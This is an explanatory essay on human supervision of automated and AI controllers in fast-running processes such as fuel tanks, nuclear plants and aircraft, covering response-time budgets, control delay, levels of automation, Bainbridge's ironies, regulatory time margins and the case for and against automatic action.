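# Human supervision of AI systems that control running processes

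## Why a running process sets the pace for its operators

A running process is a physical or traffic process that keeps changing whether or not anyone acts on it. When an operator fills a fuel tank from a pipeline, for example, the level keeps rising while the operator reads the gauge, calls a colleague or wonders whether the gauge is right. Chemical plants, power grids, nuclear reactors, air traffic and fleets of driverless cars are also running processes. Automatic controllers do most of the moment-to-moment work in them, and AI systems do a growing share of it. The operators mostly practise supervisory control, in which they set goals for an automatic controller, watch it and step in when necessary.

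Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, describes normal supervision as a search. The operator scans a large number of readings to check that each is within its tolerance, and has nothing else to do until one falls outside it. The operator then has to take over from the automatic system and actively control the process again. This takeover depends on situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the process, what it means and what will happen next. Moray cites Kelley's earlier remark that operators want to know the state of a system in order to predict what it will do. For example, whether a level 60 cm below the overflow is a problem depends on how fast it is rising.

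### Time available and time required

An intervention can work only if the time required fits within the time available. The time available runs from the start of a disturbance to the point after which nobody can prevent harm. The time required is how long it takes to notice the disturbance, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it, plus the time the process takes to respond.

Suppose the transfer should have ended but fuel is still coming in. The level is 60 cm below the overflow and rises 4 cm a minute (the figures are illustrative), so the fuel will reach the overflow in 15 minutes. The operator takes 2 minutes to notice, 6 to diagnose the cause, 2 to choose a response and 1 to carry it out, and the valve then takes 3 minutes to close. The total is 14 minutes, which leaves 1 minute to spare.

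At ten times the flow the level rises 40 cm a minute and only 90 seconds are available. The tank overflows before the operator has noticed anything. A quicker operator would not help, and nor would a computer that reacted instantly, because the valve alone needs 3 minutes. Someone would have to fit a faster valve, or start closing this one when the level was still 120 cm below the overflow. To give the operator the full 14 minutes, an alarm would have to sound 5.6 metres below it. (This assumes full flow until the valve shuts, which is slightly pessimistic.)

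*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, contains a similar worked example. Gasoline enters a hypothetical tank at 250 cubic metres an hour. An independent alarm sounds 40 minutes before the tank would overfill, and the operators need at most 30 minutes to respond. Their task is easier than the one above in that they follow a written procedure and do not have to diagnose anything first. They also log the levels every hour, but the log could not replace the alarm, because an operator who made an entry just before the level reached the alarm point would not make the next one until about 20 minutes after the tank overflowed.

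One minute to spare is almost certainly too little for an operator, though ten may be enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 guidance on what reactor operators do by hand during a fire separates feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew can show that an action is feasible by completing it in a timed trial. But a real fire adds smoke, noise, possibly radiation, and faulty instruments or radios. Crews also differ in physical strength and in how they think under stress, and the fire may leave less time than the analysts calculated. The Commission therefore wants operators to have enough time to recover from a first mistake. With only one minute to spare, an action is feasible but unreliable, because reaching for the wrong valve could use up that minute.

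Most running processes are slower than this. Moray suggests that designers have long understood, perhaps only by intuition, that people cannot control very fast processes. Designers have therefore either kept processes slow or automated them. The exceptions he gives are the final phase of landing a high-performance aircraft, driving at speed in traffic, and the first few seconds of a failure in a nuclear plant.

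### Why late correction can be worse than none

Many processes need a stream of corrections, and corrections that arrive late can do more damage than leaving the process alone. Let x be the error, the gap between where a process is and where it should be. Suppose that whoever is in control pushes back in proportion to the error as it was τ seconds ago:

x′(t) = −K·x(t − τ)

Here x′ is the rate at which the error changes, and K is the strength of the correction per second. If K is zero, nobody corrects the error and it stays the same.

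Suppose a vessel has been 10 degrees too hot for some time, and its operator's corrections come 10 seconds late. With a K of 0.2 per second, the operator changes the temperature by 0.2 degrees a second for each degree of error. The operator therefore cools the vessel by 2 degrees a second, and it reaches the right temperature after 5 seconds. But the operator is still responding to the old reading and keeps cooling, so the vessel is 10 degrees too cold after 10 seconds and 15 degrees too cold after 15 seconds. The operator's late heating then makes it about 21 degrees too hot at 34 seconds, whereas without an operator it would still be 10 degrees too hot. Each later swing is wider.

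Bertram, in *Delay-Differential Equations*, a set of university lecture notes, finds the point at which this begins by trying a solution of the form x = C·e^(λt). Substituting it gives

λ = −K·e^(−λτ)

The number λ can be complex. If its real part is negative the error dies away, and if its real part is positive the error grows, so the boundary lies where the real part is zero and λ = iω, with ω the speed of the oscillation. Putting that in and separating the real and imaginary parts leaves two conditions:

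cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = K·sin(ωτ)

The lowest value of ωτ that satisfies the first condition is π/2. The sine is then 1, so ω equals K, and the boundary is Kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. At the boundary, one full oscillation lasts four times the delay.

Philos, Purnaras and Sficas (2005), in *On the Behaviour of the Oscillatory Solutions of Second-Order Linear Unstable Type*, state that every solution tends to zero below π/2. At π/2 the equation has an oscillation that neither grows nor decays, and above π/2 it has one that grows without bound. Bertram adds a lower threshold of 1/e, or about 0.37. Between this and π/2, the error swings back and forth on its way to zero instead of simply decaying. The following figures compare a person who needs 10 seconds to read a display, think and act with a controller that needs a tenth of a second.

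| | Person, 10-second delay | Controller, 0.1-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Largest K without oscillation | 0.037 per second | 3.7 per second |
| K above which oscillations grow | 0.157 per second | 15.7 per second |
| Length of one swing at that limit | 40 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The controller can correct a hundred times as strongly as the person before it destabilises the process. The person has to make gentle corrections, which achieve little against a fast disturbance.

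The equation leaves out a lot, most importantly anticipation. An operator who can forecast the process well can act early, which cancels much of the delay. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, reports studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new output smoothly and quickly, with the fewest possible actions. With inexperienced operators, the output oscillated around the target, much as in the equation. The equation also assumes that the process neither settles nor runs away by itself, so it understates the delay that a settling process can tolerate and overstates it for one that runs away. Bertram applies a version with a settling term to patients whose breathing alternates between deep and shallow, and infers a lag of 18 to 30 seconds between the brain's measurement of carbon dioxide and the breath that responds to it. Real swings also stop growing at some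 point, such as when a valve is fully open or a vessel is empty, though the harm may already have happened by then.

Supervisory control is partly a way to keep the operator's long delay out of the control loop. The fast controller closes the loop, and the operator, who may take minutes, chooses the target it holds. During a takeover, the operator has to close the loop by hand, so the delay returns.

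### How much a machine does before it asks

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a ten-level scale from full manual control to full automation while studying remotely operated underwater vehicles. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a shorter version that Sheridan published in 1992. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down or recommends one, but the person still has to act. At level 5 the computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 up it acts without asking. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and decides whether to report at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

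When time is short, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because it reverses what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is busy with another alarm, the tank's valve stays open at level 5, where the computer needs approval to close it, but closes at level 6, where the operator only has a veto. At the faster flow, a 20-second pause for the veto lets the tank level rise another 13 cm. The veto may also be a formality. The operator in the example spends ten minutes noticing, diagnosing and choosing, so could do little in 20 seconds, and level 6 would in practice be level 7 with a delay.

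Advice can effectively become a command in the same way. The collision-avoidance system in airliners tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Inagaki places it at level 4 because it only recommends a manoeuvre, sometimes unnecessarily, and pilots may disregard it when they are sure it is wrong. But pilots should begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, which gives few of them enough time to become sure.

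The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, analysis, decision and action a machine does in place of a person. A single number for it also does not show how these parts differ within one system. Inagaki uses the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, to show why they need separate treatment. The pilots responded at once to a warning of high ground, but they did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier. He argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes whenever a pilot called for maximum thrust would have prevented the crash. It would have completed the action while leaving the decision to the pilots.

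AI systems in these settings now advise operators, predict how a process will develop, set targets for conventional controllers, and act on a process directly, as in a driverless car. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, found that helping people make decisions was the most common role in the studies they reviewed. This finding reflects what researchers had studied by then and is a poor guide to what industry uses today. A system's role also does not determine its level on the scale. For example, a system that sets targets for a chemical plant may need an operator to approve each one, or may change them all night without approval.

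### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, wrote her 1983 paper about plants and aircraft in which automatic controllers handled normal running and people handled the rest. Bainbridge observed that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the job, but that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. The operator is also left with whatever tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. The main ones are to watch the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

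Taking over requires skills that fade without use, especially judging how strongly to adjust the process and when. An expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again, who has to wait for feedback and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from a misjudged correction. Knowledge of the process also fades, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice because people acquire this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

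The operator also needs a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants manually would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over at once doesn't have that time and has to make decisions with minimal information. Something has probably already gone wrong, so the situation calls for unusual actions and an operator with more skill and a lighter workload than average. People perform worse when they must take over a process they have only been watching. Researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and many experiments have measured it.

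Bainbridge cites vigilance studies that Mackworth published in 1950 to show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the process, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also mask a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

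The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, weigh more variables and apply more exact criteria, so no person can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge from a higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for saying which ones to accept.

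The argument is hard to refute when someone must verify each decision before it takes effect, but it leaves other kinds of checking open. Engineers can test the rules beforehand, a second machine can check the first at machine speed, and an operator can watch the outcome, though only after part of the available time has passed. The argument also assumes that someone has fully specified the decisions. AI makes checking harder because a system that has learned from data may have no readable set of rules to check against. Bach and colleagues list the difficulty of predicting such systems and tracing their errors among the inherent technical risks.

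### What to do about fast failures

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a process can fail and whether it has a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can wait without harm, such as a plant that is shut down or a vehicle that is parked. Where shutdown is simple and inexpensive, the automatic system should shut the process down. Where the process can stay safe without intervention for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Neither option is available for an aircraft in flight, so a person or an automatic system has to keep it stable.

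In some processes, such as a pressurised-water reactor, failures can unfold within a few seconds and without warning, so even an operator with a perfect picture of the plant could not respond in time. These failures need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

When failures develop somewhat more slowly, people can gain time by taking actions they have practised until they no longer have to think about them. This works only if they practise often on a realistic simulator and the engineers understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If the response requires more separate actions than a person can complete in time, the machine should perform some of them and a highly practised operator the rest. Such practice is expensive, and she calls it perhaps the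 final irony that the most successful automation, which rarely requires human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. She also suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators would have welcomed this. At one plant she knew of, they switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

When a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, Bainbridge recommends that the computer use methods and criteria the operator understands, at a rate the operator can follow, even if another method is technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace back through the decisions to find where the disagreement begins. Slowing the computer down does not help with a failure that takes seconds, and it does not always help with slower failures. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which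 performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

Even for a tank, each of these solutions has drawbacks. At the slower flow, operators who had practised responding to an early alarm would avoid most of the six minutes of diagnosis. At the faster flow, only an automatic shut-off with a quicker valve would be enough. But closing a valve quickly against moving liquid sends a surge of pressure back up the pipeline, and *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* lists pressure surge as a practical difficulty to resolve before sites could fit automatic shut-off.

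These answers lead to three views about who should act when time is short. People who hold that a person must decide cite the slowed computer and the practised action that gives operators more time. They think the process must allow time for human judgement, and that if it cannot, this is a reason not to build it. People who would let machines act alone point to failures that take seconds, where waiting for approval means accepting the accident. Inagaki observes that giving a computer this authority may conflict with many designers' principle that the human must remain the final authority over the automation. He thinks only models, simulations and experiments can settle the matter.

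The remaining view is that people and machines should be designed as one control system. It develops the idea of giving some actions to the machine and the rest to a trained operator. Inagaki would also have control pass back and forth between them as workload and conditions change. Someone then has to decide when to transfer control, and that decision also takes time.

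## The view that a person must decide and the process must leave time for it

US aviation regulations give an airliner's pilot in command essentially unlimited authority, because that pilot is responsible for the flight's safety. Billings (1991) starts from this rule in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. He wrote his guidelines at NASA, when computers could already do nearly all the continuous work of flying, and asked what pilots would need to stay in charge of those computers. He argues that pilots have to take an active part in the flight and have current information about it. The automatic systems have to behave predictably, because a pilot recognises a fault by comparing what a system is doing with what it normally does. His conclusion begins, "Humans must remain in command of flight and air traffic operations."

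Command in this sense allows a lot of automation. A pilot can hand steering to an autopilot and navigation to a computer. But Billings suggested that no change to the flight plan should take effect until the pilot had seen its consequences and actively agreed to it. He would have confined AI largely to advice. Researchers were then building systems that offered pilots and controllers a set of options and let them choose. He thought AI should start with non-critical work, such as managing an electronic library, and that decision-making systems should probably not adapt with experience, because pilots would find them harder to predict.

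Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale implies that each step towards automation takes some control away from a person. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) rejects this trade-off and puts human control and automation on separate axes. He wants most complex systems to have a high level of both. One of his examples is a pump that gives hospital patients pain relief. The patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more medicine, software chooses a suitable dose from sensor readings and the patient's history, and an interlock prevents an overdose. Hospital staff watch hundreds of pumps from a control centre.

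Shneiderman leaves the measurement of control to future research, so the two axes do not show how much control a particular operator has. A rough test is whether the operator can change the outcome before the harm occurs. An operator who cannot has little control, however good the display is. Shneiderman accepts this for airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, where "there is no time for human intervention or control." In these cases he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

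### Reasons to give a person the last word

Billings's main reason is that aircraft sometimes fail in ways nobody predicted. He cites a United Airlines DC-10 whose tail engine broke apart in 1989. The debris disabled the hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces, and the crew found they could steer roughly by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. They crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and more than half of the people on board survived. No procedure covered this failure, but the crew had about 45 minutes to work out what to do. Their ingenuity would probably have helped little if they had had less than a minute.

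Billings doubted that computers would ever match this flexibility, but that doubt is less convincing now. Ford's *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (2026) describes a pilot project at Borouge's Ruwais petrochemical plant in which an AI agent identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal oversight. (Ford works for Honeywell, a partner in the project.) The argument from unforeseen events now depends more on what engineers can show in advance. They cannot test either an AI system or an operator on failures they have not thought of, but an operator is a second judge who is unlikely to make all the same mistakes as the AI.

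People also know things that the sensors do not measure. Shneiderman notes that a pain pump's sensors cannot assess the patient's pain, which is why the patient has the trigger. In a plant, an operator may know that a maintenance crew is standing next to a valve that the computer is about to open. Even Ford, who wants to give AI more authority, warns that a recommendation based on isolated data can be technically correct and still wrong for the actual conditions.

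Goals can also conflict. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, describes a project in which engineers had to protect a steam system against high temperature. Other parts of the refinery depended on the steam, and losing it could have set off a cascade of safety shutdowns. An automatic trip that protects one pipe may therefore cause problems elsewhere. Engineers can rank such goals in advance, but the right ranking may depend on what else is happening at the time.

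The last reason is that someone should be able to refuse. Shneiderman's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The designers believed the system could not fail and left it out of the pilots' manual, and the pilots were not trained to override it. In PERA's *Risks of AI Interfaces in Process Plants*, the engineer Gary Rathwell warns of serious consequences if AI takes control from plant operators, whose procedures have evolved so that they can always intervene. But his minimum requirement is that an AI agent explain its actions after taking them, which is level 7 on the scale. At that level, an operator may be able to reverse an action but cannot refuse it.

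The engineer R. M. Modi argues in *Integrate people into process safety* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) that no technology can completely replace human awareness and decision-making. But Modi adds that an operator's wrong or late response can itself start an incident.

### Ways of buying time

On Billings's version of this view, an operation that leaves the pilot no time to decide is badly designed, even if a computer can fly it. His guidelines include a rule that flight operations should stay within the human operator's capacities. In 1991 the main exceptions were landings with cloud below 200 feet and visibility under half a mile, which airlines entrusted to automatic systems. Congested airports wanted to add others, such as simultaneous approaches to closely spaced runways. Billings thought these would be safe only if pilots could follow everything that was happening and had a quick way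 out.

A larger buffer, such as more empty space above a tank's alarm level, gives the operator more time to decide. In nuclear plants the effect can be large. The steam generators in reactors of the type at Three Mile Island hold little water and can boil dry in less than a minute if the feedwater fails. In the more common U-tube design, this takes about 15 minutes.

A larger buffer of a dangerous material can do more damage. At the Buncefield fuel depot, the total stock affected how long the fire lasted. But according to an article published by IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, the pipeline's flow rate, not the tank's capacity, determined the original release. Fewer and smaller tanks would have held less fuel to burn but might have made an overfill more likely.

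Engineers can also slow the process down. Halving the flow into a tank doubles the time the operator has to decide but occupies the pipeline for twice as long. Where an AI system sets a plant's targets, engineers can limit how fast it may change them. If it can raise a temperature target by only one degree every ten minutes, an operator has 50 minutes to object before the target has risen by five degrees. The limit also slows the system's useful corrections.

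A hold point is a stage the process cannot pass until someone releases it or a set time has elapsed. A fuel transfer could stop when the tank is 80% full until an operator confirms the remaining space. Pain pumps use a timed version, typically blocking another dose for 6 to 10 minutes. Hold points suit work done in batches but are little use during an aircraft's final approach.

Safe states are better still, because they can give a person almost unlimited time to decide. A crane driver who is unsure can stop the crane, which is the right response to nearly every fault.

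Predicting alarms can also let operators start earlier. Ford reports that a Honeywell system at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery predicted potential alarms up to 10 minutes ahead. For the tank in the first example, 10 extra minutes would leave 11 minutes to spare instead of one. But Ford does not report how often the system missed an alarm or predicted one falsely, and operators cannot rely on the extra time if some alarms may come without a prediction.

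### The first half hour of a nuclear accident

Nuclear regulators rely mainly on automatic action to give people time to decide. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets out current British practice, under which no human action should be necessary for about 30 minutes after the safety systems start. Those systems should start automatically for any fault that develops in less time than that, and they need enough capacity, such as a large enough volume of cooling water, to work unaided.

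The half hour begins when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. Let D be the minutes the operators need to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, and A the minutes they need to carry it out. The earliest time at which the designer may assume that they have finished is

max(30, D) + A

This has to come before the last moment when the safety system can start and still make the plant safe. Operators who need 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and 5 to act would finish in 17, but the designer has to allow 35. If the diagnosis takes 40 minutes, the designer has to allow 45. Under the same rule, the fuel tank would need 34 minutes, including 3 for its valve to close. The alarm would have to sound when the fuel is 1.36 metres below the overflow at the slower flow, or 13.6 metres below it at the faster one.

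During the half hour, operators can still start a safety system early or step in if one fails. But ONR does not want them to be able to switch off or turn down a system that is responding correctly to a continuing demand. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators who misread the state of the reactor cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically. The British rule gives operators time to think but limits their power to overrule safety systems, so they have less authority than Billings wanted for pilots.

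The 30-minute figure rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, facing many alarms and without a clear understanding of the plant's condition. ONR acknowledges that nobody derived the figure from a systematic analysis of how long operators need.

The American figure had equally uncertain origins. *Safety Related Operator Action*, a study by Bott and Haas from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that designers and regulators often used a "ten-minute rule" that had no written basis. An American Nuclear Society group began to turn it into a standard in 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, voted against the first draft, favoured more automation and suggested margins as long as an hour. A 1976 version set longer margins for rarer and more severe accidents, though the group recognised that it lacked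 the data to justify specific values.

Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, then had 24 groups of operators from three utilities perform ten exercises in a control room simulator. The operators generally responded within the draft's margins. The draft based those margins on the severity of the event, but the operators' response times showed no systematic relation to severity. From limited data, Beare and colleagues also estimated that operators omitted more than 5% of required actions. They noted that operators often respond to symptoms before they have a full diagnosis, so a period set aside for diagnosis does not always match what operators do.

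The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered requiring more automation. In a 1982 analysis in *Item B-17*, NRC staff assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. The simulator's omission rate was at least five times the early figure, although the two may count failures differently. The Commission eventually closed the matter without new requirements, citing better training, plant-specific simulators, emergency procedures based on symptoms, and a risk study at every operating plant.

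The US industry standard is now the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in 2024. It covers how to identify, calculate and validate the time that manual actions need. The association of western European regulators also uses 30 minutes, but counts from the event rather than from the indication in the control room. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

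These margins apply to the accidents that a plant's designers planned for. ONR does not apply the 30-minute rule to severe accidents beyond that plan, and it advises inspectors to treat claims about early operator action in such accidents with considerable caution. The rule therefore gives operators time most reliably in foreseen events, although Billings wanted a person in charge mainly because of unforeseen ones.

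### Counting the operator as a layer of protection

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to quantify what an operator contributes to safety. They estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply this by the probability that each safeguard fails. According to the Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors*, a safeguard counts only if it is independent of the original fault and of the other safeguards, fast and strong enough to prevent the harm, and kept in working order. Someone must also show that it fails as rarely as the analysis assumes, and audit it periodically.

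An operator who responds to an alarm can qualify as a layer of protection. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives a typical failure rate of one in ten demands, or one in 100 at best. If a fault would overfill a tank once in ten years, an operator who catches nine out of ten such faults reduces overfills to once in 100 years, the usual tenfold reduction in risk.

The risk reduction depends on the whole chain, which in HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* includes the sensors, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that carries it out. If the alarm fails one time in ten and the operator misses one alarm in 100, the two together fail about one time in nine, so training the operator further would barely reduce the failure rate.

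No single minimum time suits every process, so analysts have to calculate one for each scenario. If there is an automatic trip, the operator's time ends when the trip takes over. Akintoye and Harrow, in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, complain that engineers too often give these times little attention. The Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) points out that the operator almost always has other tasks under way when the alarm sounds, and that analysts cannot predict what state the rest of the process will be in.

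A worksheet in the Process Improvement Institute's *Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026) shows how analysts apply the conditions. Operators at a plant draw liquid from several storage spheres and have to switch before one runs low. The analysts gave no credit for one level gauge and alarm because the operators already relied on that gauge to know when to switch, which made it part of the cause. They listed the response to a separate alarm as a human layer because it left more than 60 minutes to switch, but noted that the operator had to be quick enough.

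The fuel tank in the first example can gain or lose the credit in the same way. The operator and the valve together need 14 minutes.

| Flow and alarm | Time available | Credit for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Slower flow, alarm 60 cm below the overflow | 15 minutes | Doubtful, with 1 minute to spare |
| Slower flow, alarm 120 cm below | 30 minutes | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
| Faster flow, alarm 120 cm below | 3 minutes | None |
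| Slower flow, alarm 120 cm below, but on the gauge that has stuck | 30 minutes, with no warning | None |

The credit is also hard to defend if the same operator caused the problem by forgetting to end the transfer, because whatever distracted the operator then may still be distracting them when the alarm sounds.

Even with the full credit, a person is a fairly weak safeguard, and some companies give no credit at all. People who want a human in command can fairly object that LOPA covers only the scenarios on the analyst's list, while much of an operator's value lies in handling the others. But nobody can reliably measure that value, so it cannot justify removing an automatic trip whose benefit engineers can measure.

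### Perrow and the systems that should not exist

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that operators of some systems cannot get the information and time they need. He started from the accident at Three Mile Island and classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. In a system with complex interactions, small failures combine in ways that the designers did not expect and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so one failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

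Perrow's main point is that serious accidents should be expected in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling, however hard people try to prevent them. Complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires immediate, drilled obedience to a central plan, and an organisation cannot fully provide both. More safety devices might not help, because each adds more interactions.

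Perrow then weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against what would be lost by doing without it. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricted marine shipping and some genetic research, and kept chemical plants and air travel while improving them. He therefore condemned a system that left too little time only if it could also cause a catastrophe and had an acceptable substitute.

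Perrow placed the systems on his chart by judgement, and others could place them differently. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and other organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents. They credited constant training and authority that shifted to whoever knew most. Coupling is also partly a design choice. A steam generator that takes 15 minutes to boil dry is more loosely coupled than one that takes less than a minute. Billings later listed coupling, complexity, autonomy and opacity among the main problems of cockpit automation in *Aviation Automation*, but he proposed redesigning the automation. Perrow's argument is most persuasive for a proposed system whose designers have tried these methods and still cannot give anyone time to intervene.

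### When waiting does harm

The main objection is that many useful processes cannot wait. A power grid has to balance supply and demand continuously, and an airliner cannot stop in mid-air. Delay can also hurt people. A lockout that protects one patient from an overdose leaves another in pain, and a driverless taxi that stops to wait for a person can block the road. In the refinery that PTQ describes, even a shutdown in one unit could endanger production in others.

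People who hold this view can answer that a decision need not come at the last second. A pilot decides whether to begin an approach while there is still time to think, and can still climb away afterward. Engineers decide years in advance when an airbag should inflate, and they can test it thousands of times. The machine carries out a decision that a person has already made. This is consistent with the nuclear rule and with Shneiderman's exception for rapid action.

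The answer works when people can foresee the danger and agree on a response. It also narrows the disagreement with those who would let machines act alone, since both sides accept an automatic trip. They still disagree about whether an AI system may invent its own response within seconds, when nobody has approved that response or has time to stop it. People who insist on a human decision would forbid this and rely on a fixed response, even when it is worse.

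That drawback is acceptable where the fixed response is to shut down a plant that can safely stay shut. It is much harder to defend for a car in fast traffic, where braking, swerving and doing nothing can each be fatal and the right choice depends on what the other drivers are doing. Requiring a person to decide doesn't help there, because neither the passenger nor a remote person could decide in time. Slower traffic would give them longer, but a speed low enough for a remote person to assess the scene and reply would make most journeys too slow to be useful.

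## The view that machines should act alone when time is short

Requiring a person to approve an action guarantees failure when approving it and carrying it out take longer than the time available. In the fuel-tank example, at the faster flow, the tank would overflow before the operator could approve the shut-off.

People who would let machines act alone point to emergencies in which a person can never respond in time. A machine that responds correctly in only six out of ten of these still prevents six accidents that a rule requiring human approval would have allowed, even if its judgement is no better than the person's. But the machine may also act when there is no emergency, and that may cause harm. Most of the disagreement about this view is over how much harm it could cause.

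A weaker rule would let people hand control to the machine when they need help. Inagaki cites the engineer William Rouse's objection that people have the least attention to spare for a machine when they most need its help. Someone with enough time to instruct and monitor the machine could probably do the task without it.

Many aircraft systems advise the pilot and leave the action to them. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, compares how much time warnings leave pilots and drivers. An airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the other aircraft is closest. The most urgent warning of high ground comes 20 to 30 seconds ahead. A car's collision warning may leave only a few seconds, and drivers have much less training than pilots.

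Even trained pilots can fail to follow a correct instruction. In 2002, two aircraft with collision-avoidance systems approached each other over southern Germany. The systems told one crew to descend and the other to climb, but an air traffic controller had told the second crew to descend. Both aircraft descended, and they collided. A machine with authority to fly the manoeuvre would probably have prevented the collision.

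### Trips, shutdown valves and train brakes

Engineers let machines act alone in emergencies long before they had AI. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When enough sensors show that power, pressure or temperature has passed a limit, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets. The rods fall in within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. A loss of electricity to the magnets also releases the rods, so it shuts the reactor down instead of disabling its protection. The fastest part of the emergency is then over, though the fuel continues to produce heat and people or machines still have to keep it cool.

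Shutdown systems in chemical plants close a valve or cut off a heater when a measurement passes a limit. They often have three sensors and act when two agree. If each sensor misses a dangerous condition one time in 100, independently of the others, two or more will miss it about one time in 3,400. Requiring two to agree also reduces false shutdowns in the same way. It helps much less if the sensors share a weakness, such as a blocked pipe that feeds all of them. The automatic system in the Boeing 737 MAX could act without agreement between sensors.

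Train protection systems can calculate the last moment to brake. A train moving at speed v that slows at a steady rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 160 km/h, or about 44 metres a second, a train that slows by 0.7 metres a second every second needs about 1,400 metres. If a red signal is that far ahead and the driver hasn't braked, the system must apply the brakes. If it waited 10 seconds for the driver's approval, the train would stop more than 400 metres past the signal.

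These systems all carry out a response that engineers chose in advance, and the response takes the process to a safe state or close to one. A false activation usually causes only delay and expense. The systems are therefore good evidence for automatic action but weak evidence for letting a machine choose between dangerous options.

### Pulling a fighter aircraft away from the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, goes further by taking the controls from the pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, or concentrate on a target and do not notice that they are diving towards the ground. The computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.

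The trigger depends on how much height the recovery needs. Consider a simplified case over flat ground, in which an aircraft dives at speed v and at an angle γ below the horizontal. It takes t seconds to roll level and then pulls up along an arc of radius r. The height it loses is

h = v·t·sin γ + r·(1 − cos γ)

At 5g the pull-up radius is roughly v²/4g, because about one of the five g only offsets the aircraft's weight. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second, with one second needed to roll, loses 100 metres in the roll and about 137 in the pull-up. The system therefore has to start the recovery 237 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. From 237 metres, the aircraft would hit the ground in 2.4 seconds without a recovery. Asking the pilot for approval would use up most or all of that time.

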